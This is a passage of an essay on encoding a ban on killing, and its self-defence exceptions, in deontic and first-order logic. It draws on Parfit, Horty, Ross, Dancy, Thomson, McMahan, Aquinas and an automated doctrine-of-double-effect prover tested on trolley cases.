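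Derek Parfit raised the issue for people in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), with an imaginary machine that scans a traveller on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. In one version, the traveller survives the scan. Suppose Ann does, and her replica then kills her. One is dead and the other alive, so they are two people, x ≠ y holds, and the rule forbids the killing. Parfit thought dying while one's replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival. Someone who agrees might think Ann has lost very little, but the rule still treats her death like any other.

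## Four ways to write exceptions into the rule

Formula (6) forbids Ann to kill Bob while he is asleep, and it also forbids her to kill him while he is coming at her with a knife. Most people would keep the ban for the sleeping man but think that Ann may defend herself. It is tempting to leave (6) as it is and add a permission. Write SD(e) for "e is an act of self-defence", leaving open for now what self-defence requires. The permission then leads to a contradiction in five lines:

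```
K  =  ∃e (Killing(e) ∧ agent(e,Ann) ∧ patient(e,Bob))
S  =  ∃e (Killing(e) ∧ agent(e,Ann) ∧ patient(e,Bob) ∧ SD(e))

1.  F K        from (6)
2.  S → K      a theorem of first-order logic
3.  F S        from 1 and 2, by closure under entailment
4.  P S        the added permission
5.  ¬F S       from 4, because Pφ means ¬Fφ
```

Here F and P both apply to Ann, K means that she kills Bob, and S means that she kills him in self-defence. Line 3 forbids what line 4 permits. The derivation doesn't use D, the principle that obligations never conflict, so a logic that allows conflicting obligations would not help.

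Making the permission conditional only hides the contradiction until someone records an actual attack. Suppose the added rule is "if Bob attacks Ann, then P S". Since F S still follows from (6), a theorem prover can derive that Bob is not attacking Ann, and it could derive the same about every other pair of people.

An author could instead give up closure, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies as the source of several well-known puzzles. In a chapter of the handbook by Gabbay and colleagues, Shyam Nair describes a further argument that a logic should not include closure because some ethical theories reject it, and a logic should not decide between ethical theories. But without closure, a ban on killing no longer extends to killing by poison. The four remedies below all keep closure.

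### A narrower verb

We could forbid something narrower than killing. With an invented class `Slaying`, the rule becomes:

```
(7)  ∀x∀y (Bound(x) ∧ Protected(y) ∧ x ≠ y →
           Fₓ ∃e (Slaying(e) ∧ agent(e,x) ∧ patient(e,y)))

     ∀e (Slaying(e) → Killing(e) ∧ ¬SD(e))
```

If Ann stabs Bob in his sleep and someone records the event as a slaying, she has broken (7). If she stabs him while he is attacking her, the event is a killing in self-defence, so it cannot be a slaying, and (7) does not cover it. Line 3 of the derivation no longer follows, because S does not entail that Ann slays Bob.

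Like SUMO's axiom for killing, the axiom about slaying gives necessary but not sufficient conditions, so someone has to label the stabbing of a sleeping man as a slaying. Defining a slaying as any wrongful killing would make the rule as empty as the rule against murder.

Adding a new class is better than redefining `Killing`, because other rules may use the existing class, such as a rule that a coroner must examine every killing. If `Killing` no longer included killings in self-defence, the coroner would no longer have to examine them, and whoever wrote that rule might never notice.

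A narrower verb suits many absolutists, who hold that some acts are wrong whatever the circumstances, but not all of them need it. Leo Tolstoy rejected violence even against an attacker, so he would have kept (6) and denied the permission in line 4. Elizabeth Anscombe criticized pacifism in *War and Murder* (1961) but held that nobody may ever intentionally kill the innocent. Her rule also has no exceptions, but it leaves Ann free to resist Bob because an attacker is not innocent in the relevant sense.

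Formula (7) cannot express that killing an attacker needs a justification. It does not distinguish stabbing Bob in self-defence from an ordinary act such as posting a letter. The rule also cannot be overridden, even if Ann could save a thousand people by killing one. An absolutist will count this as an advantage.

### An exception clause

The exception can also go into the rule itself:

```
(8)  ∀x∀y (Bound(x) ∧ Protected(y) ∧ x ≠ y →
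           Fₓ ∃e (Killing(e) ∧ agent(e,x) ∧ patient(e,y) ∧ ¬SD(e)))
```

The clause ¬SD(e) has to be inside the scope of F, because it describes the event e and the quantifier that binds e is there too. If Bob is attacking and Ann kills him in self-defence, her act does not fit the description of what is forbidden. If she kills him while he is asleep, her act does fit, provided that ¬SD(e) is true.

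A program has to prove ¬SD(e) before it can report a violation, so the burden of proof is on the accuser. Suppose its records contain only the facts that Ann killed Bob and that he was asleep. The program can't prove a violation until someone adds an axiom that killing a sleeping person is never self-defence. If the records don't mention what Bob was doing, the program can prove neither that Ann broke the rule nor that she didn't.

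English law also puts most of the burden on the accuser. Once there is some evidence of self-defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. But the prosecution need not address self-defence before then, whereas under (8) an accuser must rule it out in every case, even when nobody has suggested it.

The clause removes a prohibition without granting a permission. If Ann asks whether she may kill an attacker, a theorem prover that has only (8) cannot derive either answer. The rule's author can now add P S without contradiction, since a ban on killing outside self-defence does not entail F S.

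This works only because the operator is indexed to Ann. Suppose F were impersonal and Bob's attack were forbidden, as it surely should be. If a later axiom states that self-defence requires an attack, S entails that there is an attack. Closure then gives F S, which again contradicts the permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle of the same form, the Good Samaritan paradox, published by Arthur Prior in 1958. If it ought to be that Jones helps Smith, who has been robbed, then by closure it ought to be that Smith has been robbed. With separate operators for each agent, the attack is forbidden to Bob but can still occur in some of Ann's ideal worlds.

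Formula (8) fits specificationism, the view that a full statement of a right includes its limits. On this view, Bob's right not to be killed only ever covered cases where he is not attacking anyone and no other exception applies. Ann therefore infringes no right of his if she kills him when an exception applies. Russ Shafer-Landau defended a view of this kind in *Specifying Absolute Rights* (1995).

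Judith Jarvis Thomson objected in *Self-Defense and Rights* (1976) that Bob's rights can't explain why Ann may kill him if we can discover what those rights are only by first deciding whether she may kill him. This is a serious objection to specificationism as a theory of why killing is wrong. It matters less to a programmer, who needs the right verdict from (8) and can get the explanation elsewhere.

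### Rules that hold by default

A defeasible rule applies unless something defeats it. In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) give each rule a list of conditions that must be provable for it to apply and a list of constraints that must not be provable. In one of their examples, you ought not to kill Fido if he is a dog, but you ought to kill him if he is a dog attacking a child. They give the specific rule priority by adding a constraint to the general one, so that the general rule stops applying once the attack is provable.

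Treating the ban on killing Bob this way moves the burden of proof to Ann. The program treats the killing as forbidden unless it can prove that she acted in self-defence, so missing information now counts against her. It therefore needs no axiom about sleeping victims to forbid killing Bob while he is asleep. Ohio once put this burden on defendants, and the US Supreme Court upheld this in *Martin v. Ohio* (1987). Ohio moved the burden to the prosecution in 2019. A program could imitate English law by using both kinds of rule: a default ban that lapses when there is evidence of self-defence, and (8) for cases where the prosecution has then disproved it.

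Showing that something is unprovable can be hard. Piazza and Sabatini work in propositional logic, where a program can always determine whether a proof exists. The full rule against killing needs first-order logic, where the search may never end. In practice a programmer would set a time limit and treat a failed search as proof that there was no self-defence, so whether Ann counts as having broken the rule could depend on how long the program ran.

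In this logic, an author also cannot create an exception just by adding a rule. Piazza and Sabatini prove that a program can still derive every obligation it could derive before the addition, so someone who adds "you may kill an attacker" must also edit the ban. In their example of suicide, they follow some rabbinic scholars in writing the threat of forced conversion into a ban on killing oneself, and they use a further inference rule to derive a positive permission from the exception. They leave explicit priorities between rules to future work.

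John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) does use priorities, which let the old rule stay as it was. Write A for "Bob attacks Ann" and ⊤ for a sentence that is always true. A first attempt might be:

```
(9)  δ₁:  ⊤ → ¬K        a standing reason not to kill Bob
     δ₂:  A → K         if Bob attacks, a reason to kill him
     δ₁ < δ₂            δ₂ has priority
```

The arrow means that the sentence on the left is a reason for the one on the right. Nair explains how the system derives a duty from such reasons. A default is triggered when its premise holds. It is defeated when a triggered default with higher priority supports the opposite. A stable set contains exactly those defaults that are triggered, are not defeated and do not conflict with the set's own conclusions. If there is only one stable set, Ann ought to do whatever follows from its conclusions and the known facts.

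If Bob is asleep, only δ₁ is triggered, so Ann ought not to kill him. If he attacks, both are triggered and δ₂ defeats δ₁, so Ann *ought* to kill him. That may be right for Fido, but a person under attack is normally free to run away or even let herself be killed.

Removing the priority gives two stable sets, one with each default. One version of Horty's theory counts something as a duty only if it follows from every stable set, so Ann has no duty either way, as we wanted. Another version counts whatever follows from at least one stable set, so she has both a duty to kill Bob and a duty not to.

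A better solution is to switch the ban off:

```
(10)  δ₁:  ⊤ → ¬K
      δ₃:  A → Out(δ₁)
```

`Out` marks a default that no longer counts as a reason. While Bob sleeps, δ₃ is not triggered and the ban holds. When he attacks, the only stable set contains δ₃ alone, so the program can derive neither that Ann must spare Bob nor that she must kill him.

Horty also considers setting a threshold in the order of priorities, below which nothing counts as a reason. If an attack raised the threshold above the ban on killing, every weaker duty would stop counting too, including Ann's duty not to steal Bob's wallet. In Horty's own example, a colonel tells a soldier to ignore a major's order, but the order of a captain, who ranks below the major, still counts. Nair replies that a threshold could handle this case if we described the colonel as demoting the major's order below the captain's. For the rule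 about killing, `Out` seems simpler, because it affects only the duty it names.

That precision causes a problem if the program also contains a separate default against shooting people. The attack switches off the ban on killing but leaves the ban on shooting in force, so Ann may kill Bob only if she does not shoot him. Nair recommends on other grounds that an author list only reasons that do not derive from further reasons. If shooting is wrong because it kills or injures, the ban on shooting should follow from the bans on killing and injuring.

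Defaults also have trouble combining reasons. Nair imagines a bridge with a 25-dollar toll. Neither the film nor the restaurant on the other side is worth the toll, but the two together are. In Horty's system the toll defeats each reason separately, so one should stay home. Similarly, if saving one stranger is a weaker reason than the ban on killing, saving a million is a million separate reasons, each of which the ban defeats. Whoever writes the rule can add another default for the million, but the system provides no basis for its strength. Simply adding up the reasons would not always work, because someone with time for only the film or the restaurant gains nothing from the other.

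### Outweighed or never in force

Formulas (9) and (10) correspond to different views of what happens to a duty when someone rightly acts against it. W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that we have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and relieving distress. Each counts in favour of an act wherever it applies, and what we ought to do depends on which is weightier in the circumstances. If Ann has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and passes a serious accident on the way, she should stop and help. Ross thought the promise still matters, so Ann should feel some compunction, though not shame, and make it up to her friend.

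Standard deontic logic cannot represent this conflict, because axiom D prevents the promise and the accident from producing opposite duties. In Horty's system a defeated default is still triggered, so the program keeps the defeated reason and could derive a duty to apologize from it. A default that is `Out` is no longer a reason, so it leaves nothing to apologize for. Ross would not have accepted a fixed ranking, because he believed that no general rule settles which duty is weightier. Horty's full theory comes closer to his view by letting defaults support claims about priorities, so the ranking can change with the facts.

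Joel Feinberg's *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1978) has a case that favours Ross. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker does nothing wrong but should pay for the furniture. This is easy to understand if the owner's right was outweighed, and harder if the right never covered blizzards. (A specificationist can answer that the owner has a right to payment but no right to keep the hiker out.)

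Self-defence looks different, because few people think Ann owes Bob's estate compensation for killing him when he attacked her. She may be horrified at what she had to do, but Williams's lorry driver might be too, so horror alone does not show that she acted against a duty. An author can handle different exceptions in different ways. It seems best to put self-defence in an exception clause or mark the ban as `Out`, and to use priorities only where the person who loses out still has a complaint.

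### Conditional obligation

The last remedy changes the operator. O(ψ|φ) means that ψ is obligatory given φ. Sven Danielsson and Bengt Hansson developed the idea in the late 1960s, initially for contrary-to-duty rules. In place of a simple division into ideal worlds and the rest, it uses a ranking, and O(ψ|φ) is true if ψ holds in all the best worlds where φ holds. One suitable ranking is:

| Rank | Worlds |
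|---|---|
| Best | Bob does not attack, and Ann does not kill him |
| Middle | Bob attacks, and Ann either kills him or does not |
| Worst | Bob does not attack, and Ann kills him |

Both of these are then true:

```
(11)  O(¬K | ⊤)         Ann ought not to kill Bob
      ¬O(¬K | A)        given that Bob attacks, she may kill him
```

If Bob is asleep, we look at the worlds without an attack, and in the best of them Ann does not kill him. If he attacks, we look at the middle row, where she kills him in some worlds and not in others, so she is permitted to do either. These results are consistent because an obligation in this logic may no longer hold when a condition is added.

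The condition here is the attack, not SD(e). We cannot use "Ann kills Bob in self-defence" as the condition, because she kills him in every world where it holds, so killing him would be obligatory given that condition. A condition should describe her circumstances before she acts. But (11) also lets Ann use the attack as a pretext for killing a man she could easily have pushed away. To prevent this, we can add a rule that, given the attack, forbids her to kill Bob except in self-defence.

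Because an obligation can be dropped when a condition is added, the ban on killing may fail to cover cases it should. If the ranking is transitive and any two worlds are comparable, the ban carries over to every circumstance that is itself permitted. For example, Bob may wear a hat, so he wears one in some of the best worlds, and Ann does not kill him there. But he may not steal, so none of the best worlds contains a theft, and the ban on killing Bob does not by itself imply a ban on killing him after he has stolen Ann's purse. Whoever writes the rule must state that ban separately, and likewise for every other kind of wrongdoer whom Ann may not kill.

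The meaning of "best" also matters. Xavier Parent, in the handbook by Gabbay and colleagues, distinguishes optimal worlds, which are at least as good as all the others, from maximal worlds, which no other world surpasses. Suppose that if Bob attacks, either he or Ann dies, and that these outcomes can't be ranked, even as equally good. Then no attack world is optimal. If "best" means optimal, every obligation given the attack is trivially true, so Ann must kill Bob and must not kill him. If it means maximal, both outcomes are among the best and she may do either. The second reading is plainly the one to use here. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents an implementation of one logic of this family, Lennart Åqvist's system E, which lets rule writers test such choices by computer.

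Even with a good ranking, (11) alone does not determine what Ann should do. The unconditional ban remains true while Bob is attacking her, because the best worlds overall contain no attack. We cannot in general infer Oψ from O(ψ|φ) and φ. A programmer therefore has to add an instruction, such as "take everything known about the situation as the condition".

It is also unclear from (11) whether killing Bob is a forgivable breach of the ban or no breach at all. Leendert van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan (1995) distinguished cancelling an obligation from overshadowing it. An exception cancels an obligation, while a violation only overshadows it, leaving it in force. A ranking of worlds can be the same in both cases, so a specificationist and a follower of Ross could both accept (11), and neither could use it to refute the other.

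### Whether the list of exceptions ends

Each method requires whoever writes the rule to know the exceptions in advance, and self-defence is only one of them. Someone might add an exception for killing at the victim's request, then exclude requests made under pressure, then restore the exception for victims who had freely decided before the pressure began. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, thinks no finite set of principles can capture how such considerations work.

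Ross thought we can list our duties but cannot rank them once and for all, and Dancy denies that we can even list them. If Ann borrows a book from Bob, that is normally a reason to return it to him, but in Dancy's view she no longer has any reason to do so if she learns that he stole it from the library. A consideration that normally counts against an act can even count in its favor, as when a protester breaks an unjust law partly because it is the law. On this view, the fact that an act would kill someone might not always count against it. A good judge of such cases relies on a skill, which Dancy compares to knowing how to do something, rather than on a stored list.

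Henry Sidgwick had also collected exceptions to ordinary moral rules, in *The Methods of Ethics*, but he concluded that the utilitarian principle best explains why the rules hold in some cases and fail in others. If he is right, an author could replace the list of exceptions with that principle. Ross's promise case is a counterexample. Ross thought we should keep a promise even if helping a stranger instead would do equal good.

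Nair argues that Horty's system weakens the case for particularism. A default can lose its force through `Out`, and priorities can shift with the facts, so a fixed set of defaults can reproduce the changes in reasons that impressed Dancy. Those changes therefore do not prove that there are no principles behind the reasons. But a particularist can accept the system and still say that the defaults merely record what would be a reason in which situation. Encoding the stolen book after Dancy has described it also does not show that anyone could have written the default beforehand.

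Richard Holton gave a different reply in *Principles and Particularisms* (2002). Holton accepts that no finite set of principles may be enough for the whole of ethics, but denies that this makes every principle false. A moral argument can contain a premise that Holton calls "That's it", which means roughly that nothing else about the case would overturn the verdict:

```
Ann's act is a killing of another person.
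That's it.
If an act is a killing of another person, and that's it, the act is wrong.
Therefore Ann's act is wrong.
```

This argument is valid in ordinary logic. If we learn that Bob was attacking her, the argument is still valid, but its premise "That's it" is false, so it no longer supports the conclusion. We then need another principle that mentions the attack, with its own "That's it". Every correct verdict could follow from some finite set of premises in this way, even if no finite set covers all the verdicts.

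Holton denies that the principle has been reduced to the trivial claim that killing is wrong except when it isn't. A comparison supports him, because "If an act is a gift of flowers, and that's it, the act is wrong" is false. The principle is therefore a claim about killing in particular, that it makes an act wrong when nothing else intervenes.

Holton's reply answers Dancy's argument against true principles, but it helps a programmer less. A default rule requires only that the program be unable to prove any exception it knows about, whereas the premise "That's it" must be true, which rules out even exceptions nobody has thought of. A program can assume that premise after searching its records, but it cannot derive it from them. If Bob was attacking Ann and no one recorded the attack, the program will reach the wrong verdict by a valid argument.

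## What the self-defence exception has to say

Formula (8) forbids Ann to kill Bob except in self-defence, but its predicate SD(e) is still undefined and has too few places. Suppose Bob attacks Ann and she throws a grenade that kills both him and a passing neighbour. This is one event with two victims. If SD(e) is true of it because Bob was attacking, then (8) does not forbid killing the neighbour either. The predicate needs places for the killer and the victim, so that one explosion can be self-defence against Bob without being self-defence against the neighbour.

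The usual conditions then look like this, with t for a threat and v for the person in danger:

```
(12)  SD(e,x,y) ↔ ∃t∃v (from(t,y) ∧ against(t,v)
                        ∧ Unjust(t) ∧ Imminent(t,e)
                        ∧ Necessary(e,x,t)
                        ∧ Proportionate(e,y,t))
```

Ann's killing of Bob falls under the exception if and only if Bob poses an unjust and imminent threat to someone, she has to kill him to stop it, and his death is not out of proportion to the harm she prevents. *Duty and Liability* (2012) sets out a similar list from Jeff McMahan's *Killing in War*, which requires responsibility instead of the usual imminence. On McMahan's list, a person is liable to attack, meaning that killing him would not wrong him, if a threat would wrongfully harm someone, he is responsible for it, and killing him is necessary and proportionate.

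Formula (12) covers defence of others because v can be anyone. Some philosophers add that the person in danger must not have refused help, which an author can write as ¬Refuses(v,e). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a man beating his five adult children. Four of them refuse to let anyone hurt him, and one wants help. Many people think a rescuer may step in, and the formula gives the same result, because ∃v requires only one victim who has not refused. The exception only lifts the ban, so anyone who thinks Ann must defend a stranger when she can do so safely has to write a separate duty of rescue.

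### An unjust and imminent threat

The word "unjust" is there because a defender is also a threat. When Ann raises her gun, Bob's life is in danger, and without that condition he could shoot her in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an unjust threat as one to which the victim is not liable. But on most accounts, what makes people liable is that they pose an unjust threat. As axioms, the two definitions form a circle:

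```
against(t,v) → (Unjust(t) ↔ ¬Liable(v))
Liable(y) ↔ ∃t (from(t,y) ∧ Unjust(t))
```

If Ann and Bob threaten each other and there are no other threats, a theorem prover can derive that exactly one of them is in the wrong, but not which one. An author can remove this circularity by recording when each threat occurs and counting a threat as just only if it answers an earlier unjust one. If Bob threatened Ann first, she may defend herself and he may not.

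This repair fails when someone provokes an attack. Suppose Ann wants an excuse to hit Bob, so she insults his mother until he swings at her. His punch is the earliest threat, so the repaired rule would let her hit back. Ferzan argues that Ann may not defend herself against the response she predicted. A formula consistent with Ferzan's view would have to include Ann's plan.

The rule has to represent an imminent threat as something already under way, such as an attack, together with a claim about what would follow if nobody intervened. It can't just require a short time between the defence and the harm, because the harm is a death that never happens if Ann succeeds, so SUMO has no event to represent it.

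It is also doubtful that imminence matters in itself. In *State v. Norman* (1989), a woman had shot her husband in his sleep after years of severe abuse. The North Carolina Supreme Court held that she was not entitled to have the jury consider self-defence, because she faced no imminent harm. Critics of such rulings argue that a distant threat usually leaves time to escape or call the police, and that when it does not, waiting achieves nothing. On their view, an author can delete `Imminent` from (12) and rely on `Necessary` instead.

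### Necessity and proportionality

A first attempt at necessity requires that Ann have no less harmful way to stop Bob:

```
(13)  Necessary(e,x,t) ↔ ¬∃a (Available(a,x) ∧ Averts(a,t)
                              ∧ harm(a) < harm(e))
```

The variable a has to range over choices, as in Horty's logic, rather than events, because Ann never carries out most of her options. In *Self-Defense*, Thomson (1991) describes a man who tries to run you down with a truck when you have an anti-tank gun. You may blow up the truck unless shouting a warning would stop him. So the program's list of options has to include the shout even if nobody shouts.

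The rule also needs to define "less" harm. Suppose Bob attacks Ann, and she can save herself either by pushing him off a ledge, which would break his leg, or by jumping off it, which would break her own arm. Jumping does less harm, yet few people think she has to jump. The common solution is to discount harm to people who are liable to it. McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, applies the same idea to third parties, arguing that a victim should break the attacker's arm rather than inflict a smaller injury on a bystander.

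Then there are probabilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, killing the attacker has a 0.9 chance of saving the victim's life. If breaking his arm has a chance of only 0.1, killing him seems necessary. If it has a chance of 0.7, perhaps it is not. Formula (13) has no place for these numbers, but a comparison of expected harms does. Count Ann's death as 1 and Bob's as *d*, ignore the broken arm, and assume that he certainly dies if she shoots:

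```
shooting Bob:        0.1 + d
breaking his arm:    1 − p      where p is its chance of saving Ann
```

Shooting does less expected harm when *p* is below 0.9 − *d*. Any value of *d* between 0.2 and 0.8 gives both verdicts above. Someone still has to choose *d*, and so decide how much less an attacker's life counts.

An option must also be available to Ann given what she knows. A hidden trapdoor does not make her shot unnecessary if she has no evidence that it exists. So `Available` depends on her beliefs or evidence, whereas `harm` depends only on the facts.

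Philosophers disagree about whether necessity is part of liability. Suppose Bob chases Ann to a cliff with a gun, unaware that she has a parachute and can escape by jumping. If he is liable only to necessary force, her shooting him would be an unjust threat, and he could kill her in self-defence while trying to murder her. Formula (12) avoids this by leaving necessity out of the definition of `Liable`. Ann breaks the rule if she shoots, but Bob gains no right to shoot back. Steinhoff (2015) holds in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition* that innocent attackers forfeit only their right against necessary defence, while culpable attackers also forfeit certain rights against unnecessary defence.

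Proportionality is a separate limit. If Bob is about to slap Ann and she can stop him only with a flamethrower, killing him is necessary but still wrong. A defender may do more harm to people who are liable than they threaten to do. The neighbour in the grenade case is not liable, so the good has to be much greater than the harm to him, and even then he keeps his right and his estate has a claim to compensation. Killing him therefore fits better under a rule for lesser evils than under SD.

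Because (8) has a universal quantifier over victims, it applies to each attacker separately. If a gang of fifty attacks Ann, she may kill all fifty. Frances Kamm accepts this way of counting. Others find it hard to accept when the attackers are only partly to blame. They would need a formula that adds up the deaths to set a limit.

| Condition | What a program needs besides a record of events |
|---|---|
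| Unjust threat | who is liable, and which threat came earlier |
| Imminence | what would happen if nobody intervened |
| Necessity | options nobody took, their chances of success, and Ann's evidence |
| Proportionality | a scale of harms, with a discount for liable people |

First-order logic can treat options as objects and probabilities as numbers, but someone has to supply the axioms for both. Beliefs are harder to represent, for a reason that also applies to intentions.

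### Three explanations of the permission

Thomas Aquinas explained the permission in terms of the defender's intention. In "Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?", an article of his *Summa Theologiae* available from the Christian Classics Ethereal Library, he argues that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. Ann's shot saves her life and kills Bob. If she intends only to save her life, her act is lawful, provided she uses no more force than she needs. A private person may not intend the attacker's death, but soldiers and officers of the law may, if they act for the public good and not from private animosity. Černý notes that scholars dispute whether this passage is the earliest statement of the doctrine of double effect.

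Thomson uses rights to explain the permission, and thinks the attacker's fault is irrelevant when one life is at stake against another. If someone has drugged the truck driver into a temporary madness, you may still blow up the truck. The person doesn't even have to be acting. In a third case, a villain pushes a man off a cliff towards your deck. He will crush you and survive, unless you shift your awning so that he falls to the road instead. Thomson thinks you may shift it, because in all three cases the person will otherwise violate your right by killing you, and so lacks a right that you not kill him.

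McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, objects that a falling man cannot violate a right any more than a boulder can, because morality can constrain people only in what they do as responsible agents. He makes liability depend on moral responsibility for an unjust threat, so a person can be liable even if they are not to blame. For example, a careful driver whose well-kept car goes out of control is liable because he chose to drive, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to others.

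Each explanation puts a different clause into (12):

```
(14)  Intention:       x does not intend that y be dead
      Rights:          y will kill v unless someone stops y,
                       and y has no right to kill v
      Responsibility:  the rights clause, and y is morally
                       responsible for the threat
```

A program needs information about Ann's mind to apply the intention clause and about Bob's mind to apply the responsibility clause. It can apply the rights clause without either.

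The three clauses give these answers to the question whether Ann may kill Bob to save herself:

| Case | Intention | Rights | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is trying to murder Ann | yes, if she intends only to save herself | yes | yes |
| A villain has pushed Bob off a cliff and he is falling on Ann | disputed | yes | no |
| Bob mistakes Ann for an escaped murderer and lunges at her with a knife | disputed | yes | yes |
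| Ann can divert a runaway trolley from herself onto Bob | disputed | no | no |

### The falling man, the mistaken defender and the bystander

In the falling man case, Bob does nothing active if he lands on Ann, so in SUMO's terms the villain who pushed him seems to be the agent and Bob only the instrument. Thomson holds that Bob would still kill Ann, just as a falling piano can kill someone. Anyone who agrees and is writing the rule needs a wider relation than `agent` for the source of a threat.

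The most damaging objection to the rights clause concerns people who block an escape. If a man maliciously stands in Ann's way as she flees a fire, she may presumably use force against him. If fault makes no difference, she may also use force against a man who is stuck there innocently, but Thomson denies that she may. The responsibility clause has a problem too, because it forbids Ann to save herself from the falling man, and most people think she may.

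Some philosophers therefore give each person a limited permission to put her own life before others'. In (12) this would be an extra clause that applies only when v is Ann or someone close to her, so a passing stranger could not kill Bob on her behalf. Bob has the same permission, so he may fight back as he falls. Defenders of this permission have to explain why it does not extend to another of Thomson's cases, in which a starving prisoner could survive by eating a baby.

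In McMahan's example of the mistaken defender, a murderer has escaped, and the murderer's innocent identical twin, Ann, knocks at Bob's house for help after her car breaks down. Bob reasonably believes that he is about to die and attacks her. He is not culpable, so a theory that allowed killing only culpable attackers would forbid Ann to kill him. McMahan's theory permits it because Bob is responsible for what he chose to do.

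A formula would need a number for the smallest foreseeable risk that makes someone liable. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, uses the term "minimally responsible threatener" for people like Bob and for those who act under duress. McMahan holds that a man whose phone a terrorist has secretly wired to a bomb is not liable, because he has no reason to suspect any danger in making a call. Yet the careful driver's risk was also tiny, and the difference between the two is too small to justify holding only the driver liable. By contrast, *Duty and Liability* objects that the responsibility condition leaves out people who are liable.

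Suppose Ann knocks at Bob's door and he kills her, reasonably but mistakenly believing that she is a threat. Formula (12) counts this as a breach because she posed no threat. An author could instead require only that the killer reasonably believe the conditions hold. This would exempt Bob, and it would also exempt Ann if she shot an attacker whose gun, unknown to both of them, was empty. But the rule would then permit Bob to kill someone who had only knocked at his door. It seems better to keep the conditions factual and record a reasonable mistake as an excuse.

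The intention clause does not rule out diverting the trolley onto a bystander. Ann does not intend Bob's death, since she would be delighted if he jumped clear, and she uses no more force than she needs. Formula (12) forbids the act only because it requires the threat to come from the victim, a requirement unrelated to intention. Weiss (2017) argues that Aquinas would not have permitted the act, because he ruled out any foreseeable killing of the innocent, intended or not. On that reading, Ann may not kill the falling man either, and probably not the mistaken defender.

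### Automating the doctrine of double effect

Later writers developed Aquinas's remarks into the doctrine of double effect, under which a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect that he may not cause as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned it into conditions that a theorem prover can check:

| Condition | Formal test |
|---|---|
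| C1. The act is not forbidden | F1: a check on the agent's obligations |
| C2. The good outweighs the harm by more than a set amount γ | F2: the utilities of the effects, added up to a time limit, exceed γ |
| C3a. The agent intends only the good effects | F3a: the agent provably intends at least one good effect |
| C3b. The agent intends none of the bad effects | F3b: no proof that the agent intends a bad effect |
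| C4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones | F4: a proof that no bad effect is such a means |
| C5. The agent would rather not have to act | none, because it needs reasoning about what would have been |

The tests are written in the deontic cognitive event calculus. It adds operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation to the event calculus, a first-order theory of how events start and end states of affairs. For example, `I(Ann, t, φ)` means that Ann intends φ at time t. Rules of inference, rather than possible worlds, give each operator its meaning, so an author can add an operator by adding its rules.

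Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a short proof to show why "knows" or "intends" should not be treated as an ordinary predicate. Suppose a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife, but does not know that the killer is Moe, who in fact owns the knife. First-order logic lets us replace a term with any other term for the same thing, so it follows that the detective knows the killer is Moe, which is a contradiction.

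The same thing happens with intention. The hunter who mistook Bob for a deer intended to kill the animal in the bushes. That animal was Bob, so a first-order prover would replace "the animal in the bushes" with "Bob" and infer that she intended to kill Bob. A modal operator blocks the replacement. Their prover, ShadowProver, alternates between applying the modal rules and calling an ordinary first-order prover. Before each call, it turns every modal formula into a single symbol, so the first-order prover cannot replace anything inside the formula.

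An ontology needs categories that match this calculus. *Modeling artificial agents' actions in context* (Vacura, 2020) presents one modelled on it, with separate parts for events, for beliefs and communication, for intentions and desires, and for obligations. It stores the contents of each agent's beliefs in a separate graph, so Bob's false belief that Ann is a murderer cannot contradict the main record.

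To test F4, the program needs a definition of "means". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord remove every statement that mentions the things involved in the bad effect, then check whether the good effect still occurs. If it does not, the bad effect was a means. For example, a stone hitting a window is a means to breaking it, because without the stone the window stays whole. They call the definition far from perfect and note that it becomes less intuitive when both effects involve the same object.

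They ran two trolley cases from a set of 19 that psychologists had used with human subjects. In both, a trolley is heading for two people. In one case, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can stop it by pushing one person in front of it. Each death counts as −1, and γ is 0.5. The program uses the agent's known duty to save the two people to derive the agent's intention to do so.

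| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the background theory | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the act | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Verdict | permitted | not permitted |

Only F4 distinguishes switching the trolley from pushing someone into its path. If we remove the person on the side track, switching still saves the two people, but if we remove the person the agent pushes, nothing stops the trolley. This is nearly Thomson's test for using a bystander, which is whether you could still defend yourself if he vanished just before you acted.

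Ordinary self-defence passes F4, because without Bob there is no attack and Ann lives, but surprisingly it fails F2. Saving Ann by killing Bob is a net gain of zero, which is below any positive γ, and if two people attack her, the sum is negative. The rule would permit her to defend herself only if the attackers' deaths counted for less, so the program would need a theory of liability like Thomson's or McMahan's before it could apply the doctrine.

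The formal tests also omit necessity. None of F1 to F4 compares the act with gentler options, so an agent who could have stopped an attack by shouting may still pass. Condition C5 comes closest by requiring the act to be unavoidable, but it has no formal test. The rule would need separate conditions for Aquinas's limit on force and for the duty to minimize harm that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* recommends making explicit.

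F1 is a problem if the background already contains a general ban on killing. If the axioms imply that throwing the switch kills someone, then by closure throwing it is forbidden too, and the other conditions never matter. The ban therefore has to be defeasible, with double effect as a reason to set it aside.

### The armed attacker

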